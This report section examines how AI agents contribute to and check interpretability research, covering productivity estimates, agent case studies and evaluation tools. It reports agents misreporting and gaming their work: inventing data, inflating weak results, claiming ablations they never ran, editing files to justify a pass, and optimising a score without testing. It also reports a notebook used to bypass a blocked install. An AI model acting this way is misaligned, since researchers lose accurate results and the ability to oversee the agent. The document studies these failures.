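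In interpretability, much of this background knowledge is never written down. Suppose the two researchers in the sycophancy project ask an agent to store the activations "at the last token". A chat model's input has formatting markers after the user's final word, so the phrase could mean that word or the last marker. The researchers know which one they used in an earlier experiment. The agent may choose the other, and its code will still run without errors and pass every test the agent wrote. A new team member could make the same mistake, but would be less likely to after a month.

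The standards people apply to real work add to the gap. METR has found that agents' scores fall substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models that lead its index of AI capabilities. A draft that falls short of that standard can still save time. If a report takes ten hours to write from scratch and an agent's draft takes three hours to fix, the agent has made the writer more than three times as fast.

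OpenAI's internal figures allow a rough comparison between test tasks and real ones. The company's October success rates were 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. A curve of METR's form drawn through those rates crosses 50% at a little over two hours, less than a tenth of the 27 hours that the best public models reached on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made a similar comparison at 80% success and found that horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

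These ratios probably exaggerate the difference in ability. OpenAI counted a task as a failure if a person stepped in at all, even though a researcher may step in just to save five minutes. Naam's comparison also depends on an extrapolation from another capability index, which could account for some of the gap. Even so, a gap of this size is a good reason not to use METR's horizons directly as estimates of how much of a researcher's job an agent can take over.

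Finishing a task faster may also not produce a result any sooner if other people have to review the work. A pair of trainees who see their supervisor once a week may finish their planned experiments on Tuesday instead of Thursday and still wait until Friday to hear that they should have used different controls.

Nobody seems to have timed the same researchers both on separate tasks and on complete projects. The closest available estimate is based on output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. The size of the gain depends on how well extra code can replace other work. With σ = 1 in the substitution formula given earlier, an eightfold increase in routine output multiplies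 research output by 8^p, which is 1.9 for a routine share (p) of 30%, 2.8 for 50% and 4.3 for 70%. These gains would be smaller if the additional code was less useful than the original.

Gains on tasks don't necessarily disappear at larger scales, and people who discount task-level results can discount them too heavily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not expected the roughly twofold acceleration it found in Anthropic's model development, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

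The table below applies Amdahl's law to a single interpretability project to show how much the uncertainty about s matters. The first row uses the result for the returning open-source developers, the second combines that result with METR's comparison of two models, and the last two are hypothetical. The final column adds checking time equal to 10% of the project's original hours, on top of the checking already included in the measured times.

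| Speed-up on routine work, s | p = 30% | p = 50% | p = 70% | p = 50%, with extra checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.14 | 0.99 |
| 2.2 | 1.20 | 1.38 | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 1.82 | 2.70 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.42 | 1.98 | 3.26 | 1.65 |

At the measured values, better agents would still make a large difference. If half the work is routine, raising s from 2.2 to 10 increases the speed-up of the whole project from 1.38 to 1.82. Further increases in s add little. In a 100-hour project with 50 routine hours, going from 10 to 100 saves another 4.5 hours, and ten hours of extra checking would more than cancel that saving.

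## Agents carrying out interpretability experiments

METR's trials timed people programming. Nobody seems to have run a similar trial on interpretability experiments, but several groups have given agents such experiments to run. They reported which steps the agents completed, what went wrong and what people still had to do, though they gave almost no timings.

### Building software and running experiments

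*You and Your Research Agent*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2025, distinguishes between two jobs an agent can do with code, developing software and running experiments. The first should produce a program that is efficient and easy to maintain, and the second a conclusion that is valid and informative. Companies had built most agents for software development, which had more training data, customers and benchmarks.

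Goodfire built an agent called Scribe to run experiments. In an early test, Goodfire's researchers gave Scribe the genomics model Evo 2, an SAE for that model, the genome of the bacterium *E. coli* and some example code, and asked it to find interesting features. Scribe returned several, including one that activates on the DNA for ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's machinery for making proteins. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already described that feature in their preprint on Evo 2, so Scribe's answer was easy to check, but the feature was not a new discovery.

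Other tests had narrower goals. In one, Scribe steered Flux, an image-generation model, using the difference between its activations for smiling and frowning faces. Scribe needed only a minimal description of this method, which the sycophancy project also used. In another, Scribe located the neurons that let GPT-2, an early language model, recite the digits of pi, and examined how redundantly the model stores those digits.

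Goodfire's main practical lesson was to give the agent a live notebook, a document that runs code in small blocks and keeps everything in memory between them. Without one, an agent has to rerun its whole script after each error. If the script spends four minutes loading a model and then stops at a misspelt name, the agent corrects the name and waits another four minutes. In a notebook, the model stays loaded and the agent reruns only the block that failed.

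Notebooks also make the work easier for people to check. A notebook keeps the code, plots and comments from one experiment together, whereas agents that used scripts tended to leave many nearly identical files with confusing names. However, notebooks can weaken security. Goodfire saw agents try to install software, get blocked by a permission setting, and then run the same command through the notebook.

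### Errors that favour a positive result

An experiment usually has no equivalent of a software test, so the agent has to judge when to stop and whether a surprising number is real. Goodfire found its agents biased towards optimism, and described three kinds of error.

The company calls it "shortcutting" when an agent cuts corners to produce the expected output. For example, an agent that can't download a dataset may invent data and plot the trend it expected to see.

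By "p-hacking" Goodfire means presenting weak results in a flattering way. An agent might build its write-up around the one input in 100 that worked, or describe an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal". F1 combines precision, the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of the true cases that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If half the examples are positive, tossing a coin gives an F1 of about 0.5, and answering yes every time gives 0.67.

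Agents also mistook bugs for breakthroughs, which Goodfire calls "eureka"-ing. In the sycophancy project, a probe could easily reach nearly perfect accuracy if the same questions appeared in the training and test sets. An agent might report that accuracy as a discovery, when an experienced researcher would suspect that test questions had leaked into the training set.

Some of these errors take longer to catch than others. A score of 100% looks suspicious, but somebody has to read the code to discover that a plausible curve was drawn from invented data. Goodfire expected many of these habits to disappear as models improved, and the models it was writing about, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are now well out of date.

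Goodfire called human verification the main bottleneck to running more experiments with agents. But it said researchers can leave an experiment unread until someone wants to build on the result, and work on related questions in the meantime. It saw this as an advantage over software development, where people who stop reading an agent's code soon can't change the program without the agent.

In 2026 Goodfire began selling Silico, a research agent that started as an internal tool. Goodfire advertises it in *Build AI models the way you write software* as a "model neuroscientist" that plans and runs experiments. In *Thinking in Silico*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the company's technology chief Dan Balsam compares the user to a principal investigator with a hundred graduate students. Goodfire's researchers wrote the agent's instructions by hand, and Balsam says users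 tell the company it has better research taste than other tools.

A subscription costs $1,000 a month and covers roughly five to ten autonomous experiments a week, or about $23 to $46 each. This is far cheaper than the $2,400 a day that the median OpenAI researcher was using in October, so many university groups could afford it. Checking the experiments could easily cost them more than the subscription, because if each experiment took two hours to check, ten would take half of someone's working week. Balsam warns that even a brilliant coding agent can miss a detail that invalidates its final result, and he considers debugging the skill most worth learning.

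### An overnight search for better sparse autoencoders

Agents have an easier job when every experiment ends in a reliable score. David Chanin describes one such job in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), in which he had Claude Opus 4.6 look for an SAE design that would recover a model's features more accurately.

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so researchers can't measure how many of them an SAE has recovered. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) avoided this problem in *SynthSAEBench* by building a synthetic model with about 16,000 features they defined themselves. They made the features hard to recover by having them overlap, occur together or form hierarchies. The best existing SAE design they tested scored an F1 of 0.88, while a logistic regression probe, which has the advantage of learning from the correct answers, scored 0.97.

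Chanin put Claude on a server and ran it in a loop. In each round, Claude chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE and reported the result. Chanin steered it by adding ideas to an instruction file or removing them. Each training run took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, so at most 24 consecutive runs fit in an eight-hour night.

By morning the F1 score had risen from 0.88 to 0.95, and within another day, with occasional advice from Chanin, it reached 0.97. A second score, which measures how closely the learned directions match the true ones, rose from 0.78 to 0.84. When Chanin gave an SAE's decoder the true feature activations, this second score reached only about 0.87, so there was little room left for improvement at that SAE size.

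Five changes produced the improvement. Claude found two of them in published papers without prompting. Two more were already options in Chanin's code, and he had hinted at one of those. The fifth was Chanin's idea, which Claude implemented.

The change that impressed Chanin most came from a 2010 paper on an algorithm called LISTA, which he had not heard of. An ordinary SAE of this type gives every feature a score for the input x and keeps only the highest scores. Claude's version then calculates what the chosen features failed to reproduce and uses that remainder to correct the scores:

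z = Wx + b

a = top(z)

r = x − Da

a′ = top(z + 0.3 · Wr)

Here W and b turn the input into scores z, and "top" sets all but the highest scores to zero. D turns the active features a back into an approximation of the input, and r is the remainder. One correction worked best. With more than three corrections, the SAE reproduced its input better but tracked the true features less well. A commenter pointed out that interpretability researchers had already tried related algorithms in 2024, so the idea was less new to the field than to Chanin.

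Claude also made mistakes that Chanin had to catch. In one round, a bug kept the code from testing the idea, but Claude confidently reported that the idea did not work. Such an error may be harder to notice than a bug mistaken for a breakthrough, because people seldom recheck failed ideas. Claude also kept refining its early successes until Chanin pushed it to try something different.

The improvements may not carry over to real language models. At its original strength, the LISTA change seemed to break SAEs trained on them, and at lower strengths Chanin could not tell its effect from noise. Testing one design change properly on language models can cost more than $1,000 in computing, so 24 such tests could cost more than $24,000. The agent made it easier to propose and code changes, but did not reduce the cost of testing whether they help a real model.

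Some of the gain on the synthetic model may also be luck, as with the best of the 480 sycophancy probes. A commenter who had helped automate probe research reported that a large early improvement in that work came from random variation, so the team took its main results from separate data. Chanin agreed that his study probably contained a lot of such variation. He thought the method was worthwhile even if 90% of its output was noise, as long as the rest included real insights.

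Two weeks earlier, another commenter had given the same benchmark to a group of Claude agents. The agents found a different method, which drops active features that don't help to reproduce the input, and reached an F1 of 0.989. Two people getting large gains so quickly suggests that agents are good at this kind of search, but the new benchmark may also have had plenty of easy improvements left.

### Finding one feature among thousands

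Other researchers have used agents to find and explain individual features, which is closer to everyday interpretability work. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system called InterpAgent, in which one part finds features and another explains them.

The part that finds features needs prompts sorted into groups, such as Spanish prompts and prompts in other languages. It measures how active every feature is on every prompt and looks for features that are much more active in one group, using a statistical correction for the thousands of comparisons. A language model then screens the candidates. For Romance languages, the search produced 2,453 candidates and the screening kept 18.

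The explaining part proposes what a feature represents and writes 12 prompts that should activate it and 12 matched prompts that should not. It runs the prompts, scores the explanation on seven measures and revises it up to four times. One feature's first label was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but the revised explanation was that the feature responds to informal French.

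Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared the revisions with the original one-shot explanations. A revision ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each feature had four revisions and only one original, so if all five were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. The results for the two stronger models are about what chance would produce, and the result for GPT-4o mini is worse. Some revisions are clearly better, like the French one, but these percentages are not evidence that revising usually helps.

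The same paper claims the largest time saving. Researchers had spent about a day analysing a small model of Python code by hand and identified four neurons that help it close quotation marks. InterpAgent found two of the four, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando say it cut the analysis to under two minutes. For an eight-hour day, that would make s at least 240.

InterpAgent did a different job from the researchers, who had worked out how the neurons operate together in a circuit. It looked for neurons that respond to particular kinds of code, using prompts already sorted into 16 groups, including single-quoted and double-quoted strings. One of the neurons it missed responds to both kinds of quotation mark, so that neuron's activity could not distinguish those two groups. The two minutes probably also exclude explaining the neurons, since explanations took almost three minutes per feature in a separate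 test. They do not include building the system or checking its answers.

The low cost is more convincing. Explaining a feature cost less than a cent with GPT-4o mini, and the estimate for the most expensive model was under 13 cents. Nobody would pay a researcher to test 24 prompts on each of 1,000 features, so agents make such studies possible.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on a harder version of the search. Each had to search a dictionary of 131,072 SAE features for an open model, Gemma 2 9B, and find the one feature that best represents a concept, such as Portuguese or tax filing. The agent wrote its own test texts, saw which features they activated, compared candidates and submitted one. There were 20 tasks, each with a 60-minute limit.

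The overall score averages three parts. Activation measures how well the feature separates texts about the concept from similar texts and unrelated ones. Steering measures how much more the model's output expresses the concept when the evaluator steers with the feature. Rank compares how prominent the feature is among all features with how prominent the experts' choice is:

Rank = 100 × 2r_expert / (r_agent + r_expert)

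where r is a feature's average position when all features are sorted by activation.

| | Expert feature | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 100 | 75.35 |
| Activation | 98.92 | 92.91 |
| Steering | 57.75 | 31.47 |
| Overall | 85.56 | 65.82 |

A different agent scored best on each of the three parts. Kimi K3 had the highest overall score, but Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were within a point of it, and scores typically vary by more than that between runs.

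The comparison favours the experts, who had checked most of their features against the same texts that Tan and colleagues later used for grading. The agents never saw those texts. The experts' rank score is also 100 by definition. In the Portuguese task, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the experts' feature, scoring 88.75 against 85. A researcher who wanted to steer the model might well have preferred this feature, but its average position was about 643, compared with 13 for the experts' feature, so it scored 4 out of 100 for rank and only 64 overall.

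The gap in steering is harder to dismiss. The agents could measure activations but had no tool for testing steering, so they submitted features without knowing how those features affected the output. But people also chose most of the expert features based on activations, and those features steered much better on average. The test predates Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so newer models may have narrowed the gap.

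The agents showed both good experimental practice and elementary mistakes. While looking for a feature for cats, Opus 5 tested a promising candidate on the phrases "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". It rejected the candidate because strong responses to both phrases showed that the feature was detecting the letters rather than the animal. In one Portuguese run, however, Opus 5 submitted a feature that was more active on the model's own English control text (4.50) than on the Portuguese text (3.81). GLM-5.2 wrote good controls for a feature about clinical symptoms, then dismissed a very strong response to a medical history that contained no symptoms.

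Designing controls is non-routine work in the sycophancy budget, but agents can evidently do some of it. If they could reliably do all eight hours of it, the share of the project that could be automated would rise from 60% to 68%, and the maximum speed-up from 2.5 to 3.1 times. But a control is useful only if its result is read correctly, and several agents misread theirs.

### Work with and without a score

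Chanin's agent saw its score after every run and could use it to decide what to keep. The agents in SAEScientist-Bench never saw their scores, so they had to decide when the evidence was good enough, and some misjudged this. Open-ended studies have no agreed score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) notes that the findings can vary from run to run, and that there is often no correct explanation to compare them with.

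*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for carrying out interpretability experiments. A person supplies a topic, and separate agents propose hypotheses, run experiments, check the results and send weak work back for revision. The system draws on 13,000 earlier studies and a library of 32 interpretability methods. Wang and colleagues report that the system ran experiments more reliably than Claude Code when both tried to reproduce 16 published papers.

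In one of its four case studies, Mechanist studied how models handle other people's beliefs. For example, if a prompt says James believes a football final will take place somewhere other than its true location, and then asks what James believes, a model sometimes gives the true location. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, Mechanist identified an attention head that matters for answering such questions. Switching the head off reduced accuracy from 86% to 34%, while the model's ability to predict ordinary text barely changed. This is good evidence for the head's role because it comes from an intervention and includes a check for general damage to the model.

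An agent can also complete an interpretability experiment when a simpler method would have taught it just as much. It can examine a model's activations or just ask the model questions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that current tools for looking inside models, such as activation oracles, have not given interpretability agents clear gains. Faster analysis of activations is less useful if a few well-chosen prompts would have answered the question.

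The division of labour between agents and people varied between these projects:

| Work | Steps the agents did | Steps people kept |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's Scribe | Code, runs, plots and write-up; in the *E. coli* test, also choosing features to pursue | Setting the question, supplying the model and data, checking the result |
| Chanin's SAE search | Proposing and coding changes, training, reports | Building the benchmark, suggesting some ideas, catching a bug, testing on language models |
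| SAEScientist-Bench | Test texts, controls, comparing candidates, final choice | Choosing the concepts and the model, preparing reference features, designing the grading |
| InterpAgent | Measuring features, proposing, testing and revising explanations | Setting the goal, defining the groups to compare, choosing the measures |
| Mechanist | Hypotheses, experiments, checks, revisions | Setting the objective and the criteria for success, guidance where needed |

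In every row, agents did most of the routine work, as defined in this report, and some non-routine work. People always set the goal and the criteria for success. When success is measured by a numerical score, they can do much of this once, at the start, and let the agent work through the night. Chanin doubted that his loop would have done as well if Claude had needed to train SAEs on language models, where it would have had to rely on noisy scores. In open-ended work, people have to look at each result before they can tell whether it answers the question. Agents can also propose the next experiment, and Goodfire found some of their suggestions surprisingly good.

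### Missing failures and missing timings

All of these accounts come from people who built the agent, the benchmark or both, and people are more likely to write up a project that worked. Goodfire chose its examples to illustrate what Scribe could do. Chanin says Claude also tried plenty of ideas that failed, but does not list them. Mechanist's four successful case studies provide little evidence of how often a new topic would lead to a sound result.

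Few reports on research agents count their failures. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) does, though it covers machine-learning research in general. Six agents tried to take four projects from an idea to a paper. Three projects failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth led to a paper that a conference for AI-written research accepted. The system would have looked far more dependable if the report had described only the fourth project. Four attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate, and agents have improved since then.

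No one timed the same interpretability work with and without an agent, either. Balsam's pitch for Silico is that researchers can make months of progress in days or weeks, and he points to the amount of research Goodfire publishes. But the company also raised $150 million in February 2026, so it may just have had more people and computing power. Chanin does not estimate how long his search would have taken by hand. He says he struggles to stay focused when he has to check a run every hour, while Claude starts the next step promptly. Much of his gain may therefore have come from shorter delays between runs.

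Leaving out failed attempts can greatly change an estimate of s. If a study takes 20 hours by hand and an agent completes it with three hours of supervision, s is almost 7 when only that successful attempt is counted. If the researcher also supervised three failed attempts for three hours each, the study took 12 hours in total, and s is about 1.7. Researchers working by hand also abandon experiments, so a fair comparison would have to count failed attempts on both sides.

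## Checking the results that agents report

A careful reader of the code could catch the agent errors that Goodfire described, such as invented data. But interpretability results can also be wrong when the code is right, and those errors are much harder to find.

### Correct code and false explanations

An interpretability experiment ends in a claim about what some part of a network does, but its results can fit a false claim as well as a true one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Standard analyses of the time found brain regions that predicted social emotions. The paper points to similar results in AI, where probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

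Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with randomised weights. In many settings, automatic scores for the feature descriptions were about as high as for trained models. Some of those features may reflect real patterns in the text, because different words still produce different activations in a random network. But an agent could run the whole procedure correctly and return thousands of features with high scores from a model that can't do anything.

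Ablation is a stronger test, but many explanations can pass it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute this by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or by checking whether either "first but not second" or "second but not first" holds. Both methods give the same outputs, so only the intermediate steps can show which one the network uses.

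The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit. They tested each circuit by removing the rest of the network, and kept it if it still got every answer right. They kept 85 circuits. On average, each of these could be consistently read as a set of logic gates in 536 ways, which gives about 45,500 explanations in all, most of them contradicting one another.

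Wider networks had far more explanations, while networks trained on several gates at once had fewer. Language models are much larger and learn many more tasks, so it's unclear how far the problem applies to them. Méloux and colleagues also point out that an explanation can be useful without being unique, if it predicts behaviour or helps people control it. In the sycophancy project, two explanations that predict the same effect of steering are equally useful for steering, but not equally useful for finding out whether the model recognises that the user is wrong.

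An explanation can also be true but incomplete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of an analysis that finds one component retrieving a fact about Paris but misses other pathways that do the same job. Ablating that component then shows that it contributes, but not whether it would be enough by itself.

### Comparing an agent with published research

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues compared an agent's answers with published circuit analyses by human researchers, the nearest substitute for an answer key. They built the agent on Claude Opus 4.1, gave it 20 example prompts and a list of the components in a circuit, and asked it what each component does.

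The agent could look at which tokens an attention head attends to, see which words a component's output makes more likely, and patch in activations from other prompts. After each round of experiments, it wrote several hypotheses and designed the next round. It averaged 4.5 rounds and about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar functions.

Two of the six tasks used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". One used GPT-2 small and the other Pythia-160M. In the remaining four, models had to name a year later than the one given, complete an acronym, recall an object's colour, or track what was in each box.

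GPT-5 judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones. The agent looked competitive with the experts, though it seldom matched them perfectly. But a simpler system that received one fixed batch of results and couldn't run its own experiments looked competitive too. Either the agent's extra experiments added little, or comparing final answers can't detect what they added.

An agent could also lose marks in the comparison for describing a head more accurately than an earlier study did. One such study had called a head in Pythia a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support that label. When Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. The label may still suit the sentences used in the original study.

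Claude had also memorised at least one of the answers. Asked about the GPT-2 circuit without any experiments, it listed the heads and their roles. It had never mentioned recognising the task during its analysis, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms. To find out whether it was using the evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones:

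(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy barely changed at lower values of α but dropped sharply above 0.7, so the agent depended on the evidence. Accuracy may have stayed nearly flat at lower values because Claude filled the gaps from memory or because it recognised the real pattern through the noise.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. One set of a head's weights (KQ) determines which tokens it attends to, and another (OV) determines what it copies from them. The researchers swap each set separately and measure the distance between two heads as

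d = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the swap changes the model's next-token probabilities. They then give each head a silhouette score:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here, a is the head's average distance from the other heads in its group, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. A score near 1 means the head clearly belongs in its group, and a negative score means it is closer to another group.

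| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Contents of boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The agent's groups were better than random ones on all five tasks, but clearly worse than the experts' on three. The comparison excludes the task about years, presumably because all its heads belong to one published group. The test takes few resources to run, and an agent can't pass it by remembering a paper's wording. However, it checks only the grouping, so an agent could group the heads correctly, misdescribe their function and still score well.

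### Rerunning the research

Another way to check a result is to examine the work behind it. In the November 2025 talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan described agents that claimed to have run ablation studies when their code contained none. Others claimed causal validation but had used checks that weren't causal. In one replication, the "validation" code only checked whether each component was on the list the agent had started with. Bai, Holtzman and Tan write in *MechEvalAgent* (2025) that such agents know words like "ablation" and "patching" without knowing the procedures. Someone who read only the final report would have no reason to suspect a problem.

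The full study, *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), followed three months later. It describes MechEvalAgent, which uses Claude Code and Goodfire's Scribe to check a research project. The tool checks coherence by comparing the plan, code, results and conclusions. It checks reproducibility by giving a fresh session the plan and code, but not the report, and having it try to obtain the same results. It checks generalisation by testing whether the finding holds for a new model or new data.

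The researchers tried it on 30 projects. Agents had produced 20 of these, half of them replications of known results and half studies of open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were published code from human researchers. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. These rates exaggerate the problems, because a missing software package was enough for a failure, and a check counted as failed if it failed in any of three runs. The human projects passed 79% of the checks, only slightly more than the agents' projects.

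Some failures were serious. One agent replicated the GPT-2 circuit for names and concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit alone retained −4.2% of the model's performance, which is worse than random. Another claimed to have found the circuit that recognises unanswerable questions, but ablating it did 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random components. A third reported a correlation of 0.66, while the replication got 0.72. They differed because the agent's code used only the first 20 examples, which its report didn't mention.

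Three of the study's authors checked the same projects by hand with the same checklist and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those, plus 51 that the humans had missed. The humans took 2.2 hours per project on average, while MechEvalAgent usually took under 30 minutes for projects by agents and about an hour for projects by humans. Agreement with the human reviewers was above 80% for the full system, but only about 45% for versions that couldn't run code or could read only the report.

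Most items passed, so an evaluator that passed everything might agree with the humans nearly as often as the agent did. The share of human-found problems that the agent caught, 77%, is more informative than the agreement figure. But only one person checked each project, so a second person might have found many of the 51 extra problems, or disputed them. For example, humans and the agent agreed on whether code was redundant in only 30% to 40% of cases.

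Humans also caught errors of interpretation that the agent missed. One report gave a neuron's effect as +0.13 across a set of tasks, but that number came from a single translation task. In early runs, the evaluator also showed some of the faults it was checking for, sometimes editing a project's source files to justify a pass or playing down negative evidence. Bai and colleagues mostly solved this by restricting its access to files and tightening its instructions.

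### A score that experts do badly on

Checking thousands of feature descriptions takes much less work with an automatic score. Delphi, a free tool from the research group EleutherAI, prompts a language model to describe an SAE feature based on passages that activate it. A model then uses the description to predict which other sentences activate the feature (detection) and whether highlighted tokens do (fuzzing).

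In a 2026 LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne examined Delphi's descriptions of the first 50 features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They judged that 19 (38%) had failed. Seven didn't fit the range of text that activates the feature, and seven described the input when the feature was about the next word. Two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long.

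They then built an agent that could test its descriptions on new sentences, steer the model, and revise the descriptions. They compared it with Delphi and human interpretability experts on 27 features. The average in the table includes a third score, based on text embeddings.

| | Detection | Fuzzing | Average of three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% |
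| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% |

For one feature, Delphi's description was just the phrase "so far", and it scored 97.5% on detection. The experts had found that the feature also responds to "thus far" and "to date", and their fuller description scored 59%. If nearly all the test sentences that activate the feature contain "so far", the extra detail gives the scoring model more chances to make a mistake. The experts worked out that another feature anticipates a word related to applications. Their description scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the preceding text scored 85.5%.

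Parkhamchuk and Payne take the results as weak evidence of a ceiling, because many SAE features may have no clean one-sentence explanation. A ceiling could explain why Delphi and the agent score about the same, but not why experts score 14 to 16 points lower. More likely, the score measures how easily a language model can use a description to sort sentences. This is useful for searching through features, but it doesn't show whether the description is true. The same two people set the criteria by which the experts' descriptions count as better, and 27 features is a small sample, so the experts may have been wrong about some of them.

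Giving an agent such a score can make its work worse. On one feature, the agent rephrased its description 45 times without running another experiment, for a 2% gain. It had a steering tool that could have revealed features about the next word, but rarely used it, because steering results didn't raise the score. A simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one beat both Delphi and the agent.

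Scores for whole SAEs have problems too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures. An overnight search like his needs a score that can distinguish variants of the same SAE design, and even the most reliable measure did this poorly.

### Planted answers, repeats and critics

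One way to check agents' explanations is to test the agents on models whose mechanisms are already known. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, so the correct explanation of each component was available and the agents could not have found it in a published analysis. The agents usually formed hypotheses that followed from their observations, but they failed more often when they had to design a test of the hypothesis or write code that ran.

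The planted answers also showed that a correct answer is weak evidence of how thoroughly an agent worked. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code without a prescribed procedure. It ran a causal test in only 15 of them, relied on observation alone in another 12, and guessed from the examples without loading the model in the other four. Yet it identified the overall task 76.7% of the time, as often as a system that had to test every hypothesis.

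Planted models are also simpler than real ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at describing the planted tasks, but for a naturally learned circuit in Llama 3 8B, human raters accepted only one of Gemini's ten descriptions, compared with eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. This was only one circuit, but such a large reversal is a good reason not to choose an agent based on planted tasks alone.

How easily a planted answer can be found also depends on how researchers planted it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as believing false facts about baking cakes. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Interpretability tools still found the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. It was often harder to find when the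 data used to train it was part of the model's normal training, and much harder when a model had learned it from another model's answers. An agent's success rate on planted quirks therefore doesn't measure how often it would find a problem that arose naturally.

Repeating an experiment with new random seeds or a fresh agent catches lucky results and choices that the report left out, but it misses errors that happen every time. If the code stores activations from the wrong token, for example, ten reruns will all repeat the error, and their results will still agree.

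Researchers can also test an explanation by using it to predict something new. This test is demanding if the new cases are hard, but it covers only the kind of prediction they choose. In the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, agents came close to the experts on unseen texts but not on steering. A weak version of the test is easy to pass. MechEvalAgent needed only one example in which a finding held for a new model, and had up to three tries to find one. A false finding that seems to hold half the time by chance would pass at least one of three tries 87.5% of the time.

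Critic agents can read all the code, which few human reviewers have time to do, but a critic may overlook the same errors as the agent it checks. Suppose a critic catches 77% of errors. Adding a second critic whose mistakes were unrelated to the first's would reduce the share of errors missed from 23% to about 5%, but a second copy of the same model might miss nearly all the same errors as the first. Tan says that nobody yet knows how to evaluate an evaluator like MechEvalAgent. Researchers could plant known errors in finished projects and count how many a critic finds, but they can plant only the kinds of error they have already thought of.

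In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, an agent works on the research question from a strong unpublished paper, and that paper's human authors grade the result. The agent can't have memorised the answer, and the graders know the problem unusually well. But they may prefer their own approach, and the method requires their time and a supply of unpublished papers, of which the first trial used two.

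### How much of the checking agents can do

Tan said in his talk that the bottleneck had moved in 2025 from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting what they produce. Agents could do much of the reviewing too, and Tan largely agrees, since he expects automation to advance interpretability only if evaluation is also partly automated.

MechEvalAgent flagged 118 problems in 30 projects, or about four per project. If a researcher needs 15 minutes to look into each one, that takes about an hour per project, compared with 2.2 hours for a full check by hand. The researcher would miss some problems that the full check would find, but would learn of others that the full check would miss.

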